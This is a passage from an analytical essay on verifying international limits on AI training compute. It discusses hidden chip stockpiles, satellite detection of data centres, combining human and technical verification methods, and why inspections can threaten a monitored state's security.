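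Hidden chips are the weak point of an agreement on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites that house only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study with few small sites,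 and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether this is good enough depends on how low the training limit is. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each of three limits from published proposals, again assuming that each H100 runs at half its maximum speed. The lowest limit is from MIRI's draft treaty.

| Hidden H100s | Can satellites find the site? | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
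|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 8 months | 6.4 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

Under the highest limit, any site that could break the rule within a few years would be large enough to see, unless its owner made an effort to hide it. Satellites would probably miss some sites that could break the lowest limit in under a month. Enforcing a strict limit therefore depends on records of who bought the chips and on people who know where the chips are. If governments lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms, they will have to look for smaller sites.

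A state can break a limit once without overtaking a rival. In Gan's example, the follower's own research achieves as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. If the leader had a million H100s, that would be about 17,000, enough to attract attention at a single site. A government could split them among several sites, but this would give more people a chance to reveal the secret.

### Combining imperfect methods

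*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking what large groups of chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower protections, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The six are largely independent, so one can detect activity that another misses.

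Under Gan's payoffs, deterrence needs a 32 per cent chance of a timely finding. Three independent methods would together provide this if each had a 12 per cent chance. Combining methods also makes false alarms more likely. If each method had a 5 per cent chance of producing a false alarm about an innocent country, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent. The methods may also fail together, since a government that staffed a secret site with loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

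The methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers have solved many remaining problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. If governments wait for a crisis before funding this research, they might want an agreement long before they can verify compliance with it.

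### When inspection is itself a threat

Better monitoring may also make an agreement less acceptable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. The monitored state must be open enough for others to detect cheating, but not so open that they would rather use what they learn against it than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow.

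Their model also implies, unexpectedly, that states could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting the weapon and however slow the response to it. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same reaction, at the same speed, as it would without an agreement. Neither side would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race as long as the deal lasted.

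This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which a short enough response window rules out agreement. The difference comes from the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as free because they consider the budget for inspections negligible beside the cost of arming. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If Coe and Vaynman are right about budgets and this holds for AI, inspections may end a pause because of their effect on security, but not because of their expense.

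The historical cases support the argument. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Coe and Vaynman find that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspectors could never establish that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers were most successful with limits on large warships, which they could verify by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could count from outside.

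These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection was present in these cases and affected negotiations, but governments also had other reasons to arm, so the figure does not measure how much spending the fear caused. The obstacle is not permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they judged the risk to be mild. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after political change at home, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible.

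For AI, the security risk of inspection depends on what inspectors check. Counting chips in private companies' data centres need not reveal much else, although a complete list of sites would help anyone planning sabotage. Checking what the chips are computing is more sensitive, because the code, data and models that would prove compliance are also what a rival would most like to steal, and armed forces may use the same data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tools that would confirm what a model had been trained on without showing inspectors the model. Such tools would ease the conflict between openness and security, but they still need research.

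Until they exist, fear of inspection could shorten a pause just as high costs do. Suppose the two countries in Gan's example could afford a monitoring rate of 0.0556 but considered anything above 0.04 too revealing. They would then need a response window of 9.6 months, and cooperation could last only until between months 8 and 9, rather than month 18.9.
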